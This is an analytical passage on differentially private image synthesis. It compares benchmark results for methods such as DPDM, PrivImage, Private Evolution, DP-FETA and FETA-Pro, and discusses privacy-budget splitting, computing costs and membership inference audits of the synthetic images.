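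| DP-Kernel | model | no | 56.6% | 56.8% | 25.1% | 161.4 | 50.2% |
| GS-WGAN | model | no | 41.3% | 43.6% | 21.3% | 194.4 | 29.7% |
| DP-GAN | model | no | 56.1% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 138.7 | 38.2% |
| DPDM | model | no | 57.3% | 67.2% | 36.8% | 110.1 | 72.8% |
| PDP-Diffusion | model | yes | 65.4% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 18.4 | 73.8% |
| DP-LDM | model | yes | 54.9% | 74.2% | 64.8% | 47.4 | 78.8% |
| DP-LoRA | model | yes | 65.2% | 79.1% | 77.2% | 27.8 | 83.6% |
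| PrivImage | model | yes | 68.5% | 75.0% | 78.4% | 13.1 | 71.0% |
| DP-FETA | mixed | no | 62.1% | 69.8% | 43.3% | 95.3 | 75.0% |
| Private Evolution | output | yes | 46.0% | 52.4% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 36.8% |
| Training on the real images | – | – | 92.1% | 92.1% | 93.1% | – | 97.5% |

(DP-FETA's FID comes from Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*. The benchmark lists identical image-quality scores for DP-FETA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is probably a copying error.)

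At ε = 10, the averages for model-level methods range from 43.6% for GS-WGAN to 79.1% for DP-LoRA, and the averages for the input and output levels fall within that range.

A diffusion model trained with DP-SGD is the most accurate method on every dataset at both budgets, except on CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, where Private Evolution scores 15.4%, ahead of PrivImage at 9.9%. CIFAR-100 has only 450 training images per class, too few for a model to learn what each class looks like from noisy training, whereas Private Evolution's public model can already generate many of the objects. Both scores are too low for practical use, since training on the real images gives 74.6%.

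Private Evolution's accuracy depends heavily on what the images show. Its public model was trained only on ImageNet, which has many animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10 but little that resembles the satellite images in EuroSAT. Its accuracy drops from 75.3% on CIFAR-10 to 36.8% on EuroSAT, while DPDM, which uses no public images, does much better on EuroSAT than on CIFAR-10.

FID gives a different ranking. On EuroSAT at ε = 10, Private Evolution's FID of 48.1 is far better than DPDM's 168.8, though its accuracy is only half as high. The benchmark's precision and recall scores help explain this. *Precision* is the share of synthetic images close to some real one, and *recall* is the share of real images close to some synthetic one. Private Evolution had a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.69, so its images were varied but few looked like satellite images. DPDM had a precision of 0.61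 and a recall of 0.10, so its images were convincing but had little variety. The convincing images were evidently more useful for a classifier of land types.

FID can also change with details that barely affect a classifier. DP-LoRA's MNIST digits gave 97.1% accuracy but an FID of 95.4, worse than DP-GAN's 30.3. When Gong and colleagues enlarged the images from 28 × 28 to 32 × 32 pixels, as the original DP-LoRA code does, the FID fell to 12.1. Ponomareva and colleagues also warn that FID may not track performance on a particular task.

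### Very small privacy budgets

Gong and colleagues found that the ranking changes when the privacy budget is very small. On FashionMNIST at ε = 0.2, DP-Kernel and DP-MERF had the highest accuracies, 71.2% and 70.6%. They attribute this to the fact that these methods add noise to low-dimensional quantities.

The averages in the table partly support this. Between ε = 10 and ε = 1, DP-MERF and DP-Kernel changed by less than one point, while DPDM lost 10 points and DP-LDM lost 19. But DP-GAN lost little more than one point, although it adds noise to the gradients of well over a million discriminator weights, and DP-NTK, an input-level method, lost 12. The benchmark classifies the two winners at ε = 0.2 under different levels, so their results do not show an advantage for the input level.

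DP-MERF reached 70.6% accuracy at ε = 0.2 but only 62.2% at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. A lower ε means more noise, which should not improve a summary, so the eight-point difference probably comes from chance or some difference between the runs. In *From Easy to Hard++*, DP-MERF's FID also worsens with less noise, from 66.3 at ε = 1 to 106.4 at ε = 10. Most likely, DP-MERF's accuracy does not depend on ε in this range and varies widely between single runs. DP-Kernel's accuracy is steadier, at 71.2%, 68.4% and 70.0% for the three budgets.

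The advantage of these two methods disappears quickly as the budget grows. At ε = 1, DPDM reaches 76.4% on FashionMNIST, PrivImage 79.9% and DP-FETA 81.7%. It may also be possible to improve noisy training at ε = 0.2. Dockhorn and colleagues greatly raised DPDM's accuracy on MNIST at that budget just by changing how often it trains on each noise level. Results from a single dataset with default settings are weak evidence for a general rule about small budgets.

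### Level, generator and pretraining

The benchmark cannot isolate the effect of where the noise is added, because the levels also differ in their generators and use of public images. Both input-level methods train a GAN generator without public images. The only output-level method uses a large public diffusion model. Every model-level method with a high average trains a diffusion model, and the four best pretrain it on ImageNet.

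Comparisons between methods that differ in few respects are more informative than the averages, though. PDP-Diffusion and PrivImage are DPDM with different pretraining, and all three add noise to the gradients of the generator's weights. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, pretraining on all of ImageNet raised accuracy from 36.8% to 70.1%, and pretraining on a selected part raised it to 78.4%. On EuroSAT, pretraining made almost no difference, with the three methods scoring 72.8%, 73.8% and 71.0%.

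Gong and colleagues also compared two kinds of generator. They ran DP-LDM in its original form, which works on compressed images, and with a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. Both versions add noise at the same point, by training the same kinds of layer with DP-SGD, although their learning rates differ. At ε = 1, the compressed version reached 65.1% accuracy on EuroSAT and the pixel version 48.1%. On CIFAR-10, the compressed version reached 41.7% and the pixel version 63.0%. Changing the generator therefore shifted accuracy by about 20 points, in opposite directions on the two datasets.

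The contrast is even larger for DP-LoRA. In the benchmark, it reached 77.2% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 with a small diffusion model pretrained on ImageNet. Gong and colleagues, in their work on DP-SAPF, found that it reached only 13.3% with Stable Diffusion.

The fairest test of the level itself uses DP-MERF, DP-Kernel and DP-GAN, which share a generator design and use no public images but add their noise in different places. Their accuracies at ε = 1 were:

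| Dataset | DP-MERF | DP-Kernel | DP-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80.3% | 94.0% | 92.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 62.2% | 68.4% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.2% | 26.4% | 26.2% |
| EuroSAT | 34.9% | 50.2% | 39.4% |
| CelebA | 81.0% | 83.0% | 77.9% |
| Camelyon | 60.4% | 68.0% | 83.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the three levels perform equally poorly. On Camelyon, DP-GAN is 23 points ahead of DP-MERF and also has the best FID score in *From Easy to Hard++*, at 132.2, compared with 254.1 for DP-Kernel and 278.3 for DP-MERF.

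Two factors may explain this. First, Camelyon has about 270,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 45,000, so a batch of 4,096 contains 1.5% of Camelyon's images but 9.1% of CIFAR-10's. Each DP-SGD step on Camelyon therefore reveals less about any one image and needs less noise. Second, the discriminator can learn which features of tissue matter, while DP-MERF and DP-Kernel compare images by a fixed formula. More data does not help a fixed formula capture features it misses, which is consistent with DP-MERF doing no better on Camelyon at ε = 10.

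Even in this comparison, the methods differ in training objective as well as in where the noise is added, since only DP-GAN learns its measure of similarity.

### Resolution, network size and public images

All the scores above are for images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. Gong and colleagues repeated the CelebA test at higher resolutions with ε = 10, and the average accuracy over all methods fell from 84.0% at 32 pixels to 76.6% at 64 and 65.6% at 128. Always guessing "female" would give 61.4%. Some of the methods compare as follows:

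| Method | Accuracy, 32 pixels | Accuracy, 64 pixels | Accuracy, 128 pixels | FID, 32 pixels | FID, 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | 81.2% | 61.7% | 61.4% | 147.9 | 311.2 |
| DP-GAN | 89.2% | 61.8% | 39.9% | 31.7 | 320.2 |
| DPDM | 91.8% | 78.7% | 71.1% | 28.8 | 210.8 |
| PrivImage | 92.0% | 91.3% | 61.2% | 11.3 | 106.3 |
| DP-LDM | 92.4% | 90.2% | 83.6% | 40.4 | 156.1 |
| Private Evolution | 74.2% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 22.0 | 59.4 |

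Private Evolution lost the least, because its public model supplies the detail. It also had the best FID at 128 pixels. But DP-LDM's accuracy was 15 points higher, probably because compression leaves its diffusion model with a smaller image to learn.

The collapse of the other methods may have as much to do with network size as with privacy, because their synthesisers still had only 3.8 million weights at 128 pixels. DP-SAPF, which uses the much larger Stable Diffusion, reached 90.2% on faces at 256 × 256 pixels with the same ε, so model-level methods can work at high resolution.

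On small images, larger networks improved accuracy only slightly. Gong and colleagues varied the size of the diffusion models on CIFAR-10 from 3.8 to 80 million weights at ε = 10. With batches of 4,096 images, PrivImage scored 78.4% with 3.8 million weights, 78.2% with 11.1 million, 76.0% with 19.6 million and 79.5% with 44.2 million. They attribute the dip at 19.6 million to the extra noise that a larger model receives, but the recovery at 44.2 million suggests that the dip was due to chance. With batches of 16,384, accuracy rose slightly with size, from 78.5% to 79.5%. The model with 44.2 million weights was no less accurate than the one with 3.8 million, although the norm of its noise vector is 3.4 times as large.

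The choice of public images mattered more. The team compared ImageNet with Places365, a collection of scenes such as beaches and kitchens. On CIFAR-10, which shows single objects, the methods averaged 48.3% accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet and 42.3% after pretraining on Places365. On FashionMNIST, which resembles neither, the averages were 77.2% and 76.1%.

Labels on the public images also helped. PrivImage labels them with the classes of the sensitive dataset, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 34.4 points without the labels. Longer pretraining did not help, at least on MNIST, where PDP-Diffusion scored 97.4% after 25,000 steps and 97.1% after 400,000. GANs gained little from public images, and DP-Kernel's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped by 8.2 points.

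Private Evolution cannot adjust its public model, so the choice of model is especially important. The experiments for DP-SAPF included retinal scans in four classes, where random guessing is 25% accurate. At ε = 10, Private Evolution reached 26.1% accuracy with Stable Diffusion and 39.1% with a version already fine-tuned on medical images. DP-SAPF's accuracy barely depended on this choice, at 46.2% and 43.4% respectively. For a hospital, finding a suitable public model may therefore matter more than obtaining a larger privacy budget.

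### Computing costs

Gong and colleagues measured time and memory for CIFAR-10 on a server with four graphics cards. Private Evolution has no training stage, so its generation time includes the voting.

| Method | Public pretraining | Private training | Generating 60,000 images | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | none | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 18.6 GB |
| DP-NTK | none | 7.8 hours | 3 minutes | 21.3 GB |
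| DP-GAN | none | 3.3 hours | 2 minutes | 46.1 GB |
| DPDM | none | 20.5 hours | 10 minutes | 96.3 GB |
| PDP-Diffusion | 32 hours | 20.5 hours | 10 minutes | 96.3 GB |
| DP-LDM | 75 hours | 2.5 hours | 30 minutes | 40.0 GB |
| Private Evolution | none (finished model) | none | 12 hours | 183.0 GB |

DP-MERF is by far the fastest, but DP-NTK takes longer than DP-GAN, so input-level methods are not always quick. Pretraining is done only once, and a hospital with a pretrained DP-LDM can adapt it to a new collection in 2.5 hours.

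Private Evolution avoids training but still takes a lot of computation, because it generates and compares new candidates in every round and its public model is large. The table leaves out the computation someone else used to train that model. Memory use depends partly on how many images the program processes at once, so a data holder with a smaller machine could process fewer at a time and take longer.

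### What membership inference tests add

Gong and colleagues did not attack the synthetic images to measure privacy leakage, for two reasons. Existing audits mostly target classifiers, tabular data or DP-SGD, and are hard to adapt to methods such as Private Evolution. Every method in the benchmark also already has a proven limit on leakage.

The second reason holds only if the code does what the proof assumes, and the audit of PATE-GAN found six implementations that did not. Gong and colleagues agree that tests can expose such errors and call for audits designed for image synthesis. They list only two of the twelve methods as having been tested for leaks in their original papers. The Private Evolution paper compared synthetic images with their nearest sensitive ones, and the PrivImage paper used membership inference. The benchmark's ε values are therefore the programs' settings, and nobody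 has tested them with attacks.

*SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did run such attacks, on small subsets of three datasets (2,000 faces, 924 skin lesion images and 2,000 chest X-rays). The main attack takes a real image, finds the synthetic images most similar to it in the feature space of a public network, and uses the similarity to guess whether the real image was in the training set. The attacker tunes the guess on images whose membership is known, which makes this a demanding test. The table gives the share of training images the attack identified while wrongly flagging 1% of images outside the training set. Random guessing would identify 1%.

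| Method | Faces | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on Stable Diffusion, no protection | 7.3% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| SMP-LoRA (no formal guarantee) | 8.7% | 5.7% | 75.0% |
| DP-LDM, ε = 500 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| DP-LDM, ε = 10 | 7.0% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| DP-Sinkhorn, ε = 10 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

On faces and skin lesions, DP-LDM at ε = 10 leaked almost as much as the adapters without protection. This is consistent with its guarantee, which limits the share of training images the attack can identify to e^ε times the false-positive share, plus δ. That limit would be about 2.7% at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 it is above 100% and does not constrain the attack. Chung and colleagues tested no budget below 10, so their results do not show how much would leak at ε = 1.

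DP-Sinkhorn leaked less, but its images were less useful. On skin lesions at ε = 10, its downstream accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 71.1% for DP-LDM and 73.4% for training on the real images. Its low leakage does not prove it is safe, since a stronger attack might reveal more. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly notes that a negative result does not prove an image was absent from the training set.

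SMP-LoRA shows the danger of relying on tests alone. It trains adapters against a simulated membership attack and adds no privacy noise. Chung and colleagues recommend it for its balance of usefulness and privacy, and it did well on skin lesions. On chest X-rays, however, the attack identified 69% to 94% of the training images, depending on the settings. A defence that works against an attack on one dataset can fail badly on another, whereas a differential privacy guarantee holds for any dataset.

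These experiments don't show how the three levels rank, because DP-LDM and DP-Sinkhorn are both model-level methods. Chung and colleagues did not test DP-MERF or Private Evolution.

They also attacked classifiers trained on the synthetic images, by checking whether a classifier's error was unusually low on a given real image. For X-rays and DP-LDM at ε = 10, this attack identified 50.9% of the training images, while the attack on the synthetic images themselves identified 3.5%. Chung and colleagues conclude that for such uniform images it can be safer to release the images than the classifier. But releasing the images doesn't protect the patients better, because anyone who has them can train the same kind of classifier and attack it. Either the attack on the synthetic images missed information they contained, or the training X-rays differed from the others in some way unrelated to membership.

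## Combining noise at several levels

A method that adds noise at two levels has to split one privacy budget between them. Usually the data holder spends part of it on a simple summary of the sensitive images, which gives the generator a better starting point, and the rest on DP-SGD. The combination helps only if the benefit of the better starting point outweighs the harm from the extra noise in training.

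### How two releases share a budget

The Rényi losses of successive steps add up, even when a later step uses the noisy result of an earlier one. Suppose a data holder releases features with noise multiplier σ₁ and then trains with noise multiplier σ₂, and treat the training as one Gaussian release for simplicity. The total loss at order α is

α/(2σ₁²) + α/(2σ₂²).

A single release with noise multiplier σ has the same loss if 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². If the features receive a share s of the total loss, then

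σ₁ = σ/√s and σ₂ = σ/√(1 − s).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the conversion formula gives σ ≈ 4.05, with α at 18. The budget can then be split as follows:

| Share for the features | Noise multiplier, features | Noise multiplier, training | Extra noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no release | 4.05 | none |
| 1% | 40.5 | 4.07 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 18.1 | 4.16 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 9.1 | 4.53 | 12% |
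| 50% | 5.7 | 5.73 | 41% |
| 80% | 4.5 | 9.06 | 124% |

Giving the features a small share of the privacy loss adds little noise to the training. With a 5% share, the features have 4.5 times as much noise as they would with the whole budget, but the training has only 2.6% more. Features this noisy can still be useful. For DP-MERF's labelled summary of MNIST, which has 100,000 values, a noise multiplier of 18.1 gives a noise vector about 0.21 long, while the signal is at most 0.32 long.

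Real training consists of thousands of DP-SGD steps on random batches, so σ₂ has no exact formula. The developer fixes the noise in the summary, the batch size and the number of steps, then searches for the DP-SGD noise σ₂ at which the total privacy loss converts to the chosen ε.

### DP-FETA: averaged images before real ones

Li, Gong and colleagues introduced DP-FETA in *From Easy to Hard* (2025) for data holders who have no suitable public images. DP-FETA is based on *curriculum learning*, in which a model learns simple material before complex material. The simple material is a set of noisy averages of sensitive images, called *central images*. An average of many faces shows the outline of a head and the usual colours, but no individual features.

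The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of sensitive images from one class, clip each to length C, average them and add Gaussian noise.
2. Repeat this until there are enough central images for every class.
3. Train a diffusion model on the central images in the ordinary way. This is the *warm-up*.
4. Continue training on the sensitive images with DP-SGD.

With B for the expected batch size, a central image is

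(1/B) Σᵢ clip(xᵢ, C) + N(0, σ²(C/B)²I).

Adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C/B. The warm-up uses no additional privacy budget, because it only post-processes the central images.

For MNIST, the team made 50 central images, or about five for each digit. A real image can affect only the averages of its own class, so the privacy loss is that of five releases, not 50. A batch contains about 600 images of one digit. With C = 28 and σ = 5, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which leaves the shape of the digit visible.

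A diffusion model easily overfits 50 images, so DP-FETA randomly distorts each central image during the warm-up, using two of 14 standard operations. This lowered FID by 12.4% on average compared with a warm-up on unaltered central images.

The team also tried *mode images*, which show the most common value of each pixel instead of the average. These need a noisy histogram for every pixel, and each image adds one count to every histogram, so the sensitivity is the square root of the number of pixel values in an image. For colour faces, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 550, while a batch of 12,000 faces puts an average of only 750 in each of the 16 bins. Average images usually worked better, and the results below are for those.

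### What the central images gain

At ε = 1, DP-FETA improved on DPDM, which uses the same private training without a warm-up, on all four datasets:

| Dataset | FID, DPDM | FID, DP-FETA | Accuracy, DPDM | Accuracy, DP-FETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23.4 | 8.5 | 93.4% | 96.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 37.8 | 25.6 | 73.6% | 82.1% |
| Faces | 77.1 | 41.5 | 84.8% | 86.5% |
| Camelyon | 57.1 | 52.8 | 81.1% | 82.8% |

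On average, FID fell by 37.4% and accuracy rose by 3.8 points. At ε = 10 the gains were smaller, at 28.8% and 1.6 points. The paper's main figures, which cover both budgets, are a 33.1% fall in FID and a 2.1% rise in accuracy. The warm-up added only 1.1% to the training time.

The gains on individual datasets are less certain than the average gain. Li and colleagues also ran DP-FETA without its warm-up, which should be the same as DPDM. That version reached 77.7% on FashionMNIST and 81.9% on faces, while their DPDM baseline reached 73.6% and 84.8%. The warm-up therefore added 4.4 points on FashionMNIST and 4.6 on faces compared with DP-FETA without it, or 8.5 and 1.7 points compared with the DPDM baseline.

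In the later benchmark, Gong and colleagues found a similar average gain at ε = 1, but accuracy did not improve on every dataset. DP-FETA raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 48.8% to 58.0%, but on Camelyon it scored 77.3%, below DPDM's 80.6%.

The number of central images shows how the two levels compete for the budget. At ε = 1, the DP-SGD noise multiplier and the accuracy changed as follows:

| Central images | DP-SGD noise, FashionMNIST | Accuracy, FashionMNIST | DP-SGD noise, faces | Accuracy, faces |
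|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.8 | 77.7% | 5.9 | 81.9% |
| 50 | 13.2 | 82.1% | 6.0 | 84.0% |
| 500 | 16.1 | 80.7% | 6.8 | 86.5% |
| 750 | 19.1 | 79.5% | 7.3 | 85.2% |
| 1,000 | 24.4 | 78.5% | 8.1 | 81.4% |
| 1,250 | 40.0 | 77.4% | 9.2 | 81.2% |

On FashionMNIST, 50 central images barely affected the noise and gave the best result. With 1,250, the averages used about 90% of the privacy budget by the inverse-square rule, which left DP-SGD with three times as much noise. Accuracy was about the same as without a warm-up, so the warm-up made up for nearly all of the lost budget. The best number of central images was higher for faces. The face dataset is about three times as large, so each average uses less of the privacy budget, and faces vary more than clothing on a plain background.

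The extra noise from 50 central images is also smaller than the difference in noise between two methods of adding up the privacy loss. Switching from Rényi accounting to a tighter numerical method lowered the DP-SGD noise multiplier from 13.2 to 12.2 at the same ε. Accuracy on FashionMNIST rose only from 82.1% to 82.5%, and accuracy on MNIST fell slightly.

### FETA-Pro: a stage between averages and images

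A central image is informative only if the images in a class look alike. The average of many handwritten threes is a blurry three, but the average of many photographs of dogs is little more than a patch of colour. In *From Easy to Hard++*, published in January 2026, Gong and colleagues therefore added a second warm-up stage. Their method, FETA-Pro, works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on central images, as in DP-FETA.
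2. Compute the average of 10,000 random Fourier features for each class and add noise once.
3. Train a small auxiliary generator until its images have nearly the same average features.
4. Let it produce 60,000 images and continue training the diffusion model on them.
5. Train the diffusion model on the sensitive images with DP-SGD.

The new stage is essentially DP-MERF, except that its images are now used to train a better generator. The auxiliary network is the generator of a GAN.

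FETA-Pro scales the noise in the features to a sensitivity of 1/N, half of DP-MERF's 2/m. This is valid under add-or-remove-one if the trainer divides by a fixed estimate N of the dataset's size instead of the actual number of images. The estimate must either be public or use part of the privacy budget, and FETA-Pro does not account for that use.

The stages run from simple to complex. To check the order, the team measured how varied the pixel values were in images generated from each kind of summary. For CIFAR-10, this *entropy* was 0.52 for central images, 1.06 for images made from Fourier features and 1.24 for the real photographs. A measure of texture gave the same order. (Noise and artefacts can also raise both measures, so a high value does not prove that an image contains more useful detail.)

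At ε = 1, FETA-Pro's FID was on average 25.7% lower than DP-FETA's over five datasets, and its accuracy was 4.1 points higher. At ε = 10, the accuracy gain was only 1.5 points. The extra stage took about four minutes on CIFAR-10, where private training takes 20.5 hours.

Most of the gain in accuracy at ε = 1 comes from two datasets, faces (7.7 points) and Camelyon (6.7 points). DP-FETA scored 82.3% and 77.3% on them in this comparison, but 86.5% and 82.8% in its original paper. The experiments used different networks and classifiers, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a weak run of DP-FETA may explain part of the gain.

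### Which parts of FETA-Pro matter

The auxiliary generator turned out to be essential. The team also tried training the diffusion model to match the noisy features directly, and using a second diffusion model as the auxiliary generator. Accuracy at ε = 1 was:

| Warm-up | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Camelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPDM) | 89.2% | 76.4% | 28.9% | 74.5% | 80.6% |
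| Central images (DP-FETA) | 95.6% | 81.7% | 35.1% | 82.3% | 77.3% |
| FETA-Pro | 97.3% | 83.4% | 37.9% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| FETA-Pro, diffusion model as auxiliary | 92.7% | 78.4% | 29.9% | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| FETA-Pro, no auxiliary | 90.6% | 77.2% | 29.8% | 67.0% | 80.5% |

Only the features of finished images can be compared with the noisy summary. A GAN generator makes a finished image in one pass, so it is easy to work out how to change its weights. A diffusion model needs many passes, 50 in this experiment, and the gradient has to be computed back through all of them. On faces, warming up without an auxiliary generator did worse than no warm-up at all, so a poor warm-up can harm the final model.

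Each kind of summary also helps on its own. On Camelyon, FID was 111.9 without a warm-up, 52.8 with central images and 45.2 with Fourier features. Using central images and then Fourier features gave 31.0, while the reverse order gave 37.7. Training on both at once was usually worse than training on them in sequence. These differences fit the idea that training should move from simple to complex, although they come from single runs.

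FashionMNIST is an exception for FID. The paper reports that FETA-Pro improves on DPDM by 47.9% there, based on an FID of 53.5 for DPDM. But its main results list DPDM's FID as 28.8, which would make the improvement only about 3%. Compared with 28.8, neither kind of summary alone improved FID, though accuracy rose.

### Dividing the budget among three stages

Gong and colleagues tested 25 ways to divide the budget at ε = 1. They recommend the smallest share for the central images, a larger one for the Fourier features and the largest for DP-SGD. In the most accurate runs on MNIST and FashionMNIST, these shares of the Rényi loss were 0.3%, 2.9% and 96.8%. With these shares, the warm-ups increase the DP-SGD noise by less than 2%, according to the formula for two releases.

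A poor division of the privacy budget between levels can cancel the benefit of combining them. Accuracy on FashionMNIST ranged from 73.7% to 83.4% depending on the division, and the lowest score is below DPDM's 76.4%. In one run on MNIST, the central images used about 81% of the budget, and accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

The optimum is uncertain, partly because the listed DP-SGD noise does not always match the listed shares. In one pair of settings, the share for DP-SGD falls from 96.8% to 94.8%. Its noise multiplier should rise by about 1% under the inverse-square rule, but it rises from 15.4 to 37.7. The search for the optimum also uses sensitive images, and the stated ε does not cover it. A data holder could avoid the search by fixing a small share for the warm-ups in advance.

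Dividing the privacy budget better can bring only limited gains. At ε = 10, FETA-Pro reached 88.1% on FashionMNIST and 95.2% on faces, and removing all noise raised these results only to 91.0% and 95.3%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, it reached 47.0%, far below the 78.4% of PrivImage, which pretrains on selected public photographs. Noisy summaries evidently do not replace public images that closely resemble the sensitive ones.

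### Adding central images to other methods

If central images help DPDM, they might help other methods too. In the benchmark, Gong and colleagues added them to eleven method variants, counting their privacy loss within the same total budget. Private Evolution was left out because it trains nothing. Accuracy on FashionMNIST at ε = 10 was:

| Method | Original | With central images |
|---|---|---|
| DP-MERF | 62.2% | 57.7% |
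| DP-NTK | 76.3% | 70.6% |
| DP-Kernel | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GS-WGAN | 56.7% | 58.9% |
| DP-GAN | 70.3% | 55.4% |
| DPDM | 85.6% | 87.3% |
| PDP-Diffusion | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| DP-LDM, on pixels | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| DP-LDM, on compressed images | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| DP-LoRA | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| PrivImage | 87.1% | 86.4% |
| Average | 76.8% | 75.6% |

The average drops only because of DP-GAN. Without DP-GAN, the average is 77.5% before the warm-up is added and 77.6% after. DP-GAN depends on a balance between its generator and discriminator, which the warm-up may have upset, but one run is not enough to confirm it. DP-MERF's accuracy varied by eight points between runs in the same benchmark, so its loss of 4.5 points may be due to chance.

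For the six methods without public pretraining, central images consistently improved a measure of image quality that also penalises copying. The measure improved even for DP-GAN, DP-MERF and DP-NTK, whose classification accuracy fell, so better image quality again did not guarantee a better classifier.

### Adding data selection to other methods

PrivImage uses a noisy count of public labels to choose its pretraining images, and other methods can use the same selection. Gong and colleagues compared pretraining on all of ImageNet with pretraining on a matching 5% and on a random 5%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10 was:

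| Method | All of ImageNet | Matching 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-Diffusion | 70.1% | 78.9% | 53.8% |
| DP-LDM, on pixels | 69.9% | 74.8% | 55.2% |
| DP-LDM, on compressed images | 64.8% | 68.3% | 55.2% |
| DP-LoRA | 77.2% | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| DP-FETA | 61.4% | 62.2% | 49.2% |
| Private Evolution | 54.7% | 67.7% | 52.6% |
| DP-Kernel | 24.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| DP-GAN | 28.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |

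Every diffusion method gained from selection, and the random subset shows that the gain came from the choice of images, not from using fewer. PDP-Diffusion with selected images is the same method as PrivImage, so its result repeats an earlier one. DP-FETA and DP-LoRA gained the least, about one point each. The GAN-based methods showed no clear pattern.

The result for Private Evolution is harder to interpret. Its accuracy of 54.7% is below the 75.3% it reached elsewhere in the benchmark with a finished public model, so this test presumably used a weaker model. Adding 5% of randomly chosen images to the matching 5% lowered its accuracy to 39.4%, below the score for random images alone. The gain of 13 points suggests that Private Evolution benefits from a model trained on relevant images, but a data holder who can use a strong public model may gain nothing from training a smaller one on selected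 images.

Selection comes before any training, so it can change the set of public images without disrupting later stages, whereas a warm-up changes an already pretrained model.

### Why a warm-up can damage a pretrained model

A pretrained model has already learned edges, textures and many objects. Central images contain almost none of this detail, so then training the model on them may weaken its ability to produce it, which DP-SGD has to restore with noisy gradients and a limited number of steps. Li and colleagues suggested this explanation in the DP-FETA paper and pointed out that the later stage has more influence.

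The FETA-Pro results support this. Gong and colleagues added both warm-ups to PDP-Diffusion and PrivImage after pretraining and tested them on four datasets at ε = 1. FID worsened in all eight comparisons, rising from 12.3 to 23.1 for PrivImage on faces. Accuracy rose in five cases and fell in three, by about two points at most. The warm-ups seem to have reduced detail while still helping the models learn something about the classes. Gong and colleagues advise against combining the warm-ups with pretraining.

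The damage may be greater when telling the classes apart requires detail. In the data-selection test on CIFAR-10, PDP-Diffusion and DP-FETA differ mainly in the central images. PDP-Diffusion reached 70.1% with all of ImageNet and DP-FETA reached 61.4%, and the gap grew to almost 17 points with the matching 5% of ImageNet. If both methods had the same pretraining, the central images removed much of its benefit.

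However, central images can also help a pretrained model. In the DP-FETA paper, adding them to PrivImage at ε = 1 raised accuracy on all four datasets, such as from 80.6% to 84.7% on faces. FID improved on the two greyscale datasets, for which ImageNet had fewer relevant details, but worsened on faces and Camelyon.

Mixing central images into the public pretraining data avoided most of the damage. When Li and colleagues tried this with PDP-Diffusion, accuracy at ε = 1 rose from 87.5% to 96.1% on MNIST and from 80.6% to 86.8% on faces, and stayed at 81.8% on Camelyon. FID improved on three datasets and was nearly unchanged on Camelyon. This suggests that the order of training causes much of the problem, since with mixed data no later stage of blurry images overwrites the detail. The team were less enthusiastic, because the mixture did not consistently beat central images alone, and a few hundred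 central images can have little influence among a million photographs.

### Joining Private Evolution with private training

Private Evolution fails when its public model cannot produce images like the sensitive ones, and private training can change what a model produces. In the 2025 benchmark, Gong and colleagues suggested combining the two methods but did not test the combination.

A data holder could first adapt a public model with DP-SGD and then use noisy votes to select among its images. The votes would add to the privacy loss, but a small share of the budget could cover them. In the example with ε = 1 at the start of this section, giving the votes 10% of the Rényi loss would increase the training noise by about 5%. Over eight rounds, each vote count would have noise with a standard deviation of

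4.05 · √8 / √0.1 ≈ 36 votes.

With 55,000 sensitive images and 1,000 candidates, the average count is 55 votes. A single round would need noise of only about 13 votes, so the stronger candidates would still stand out.

The combination would lose one of Private Evolution's main advantages, because the data holder would need access to the model's weights and the hardware for private training. It might also help little, because if DP-SGD has already brought the model close to the sensitive images, noisy voting can move the collection further away, as the theory of Private Evolution predicts for a good starting set. The combination looks most promising where private training teaches the model to generate a new kind of image but leaves the proportions of different kinds wrong, since votes can correct the proportions without changing the weights again.
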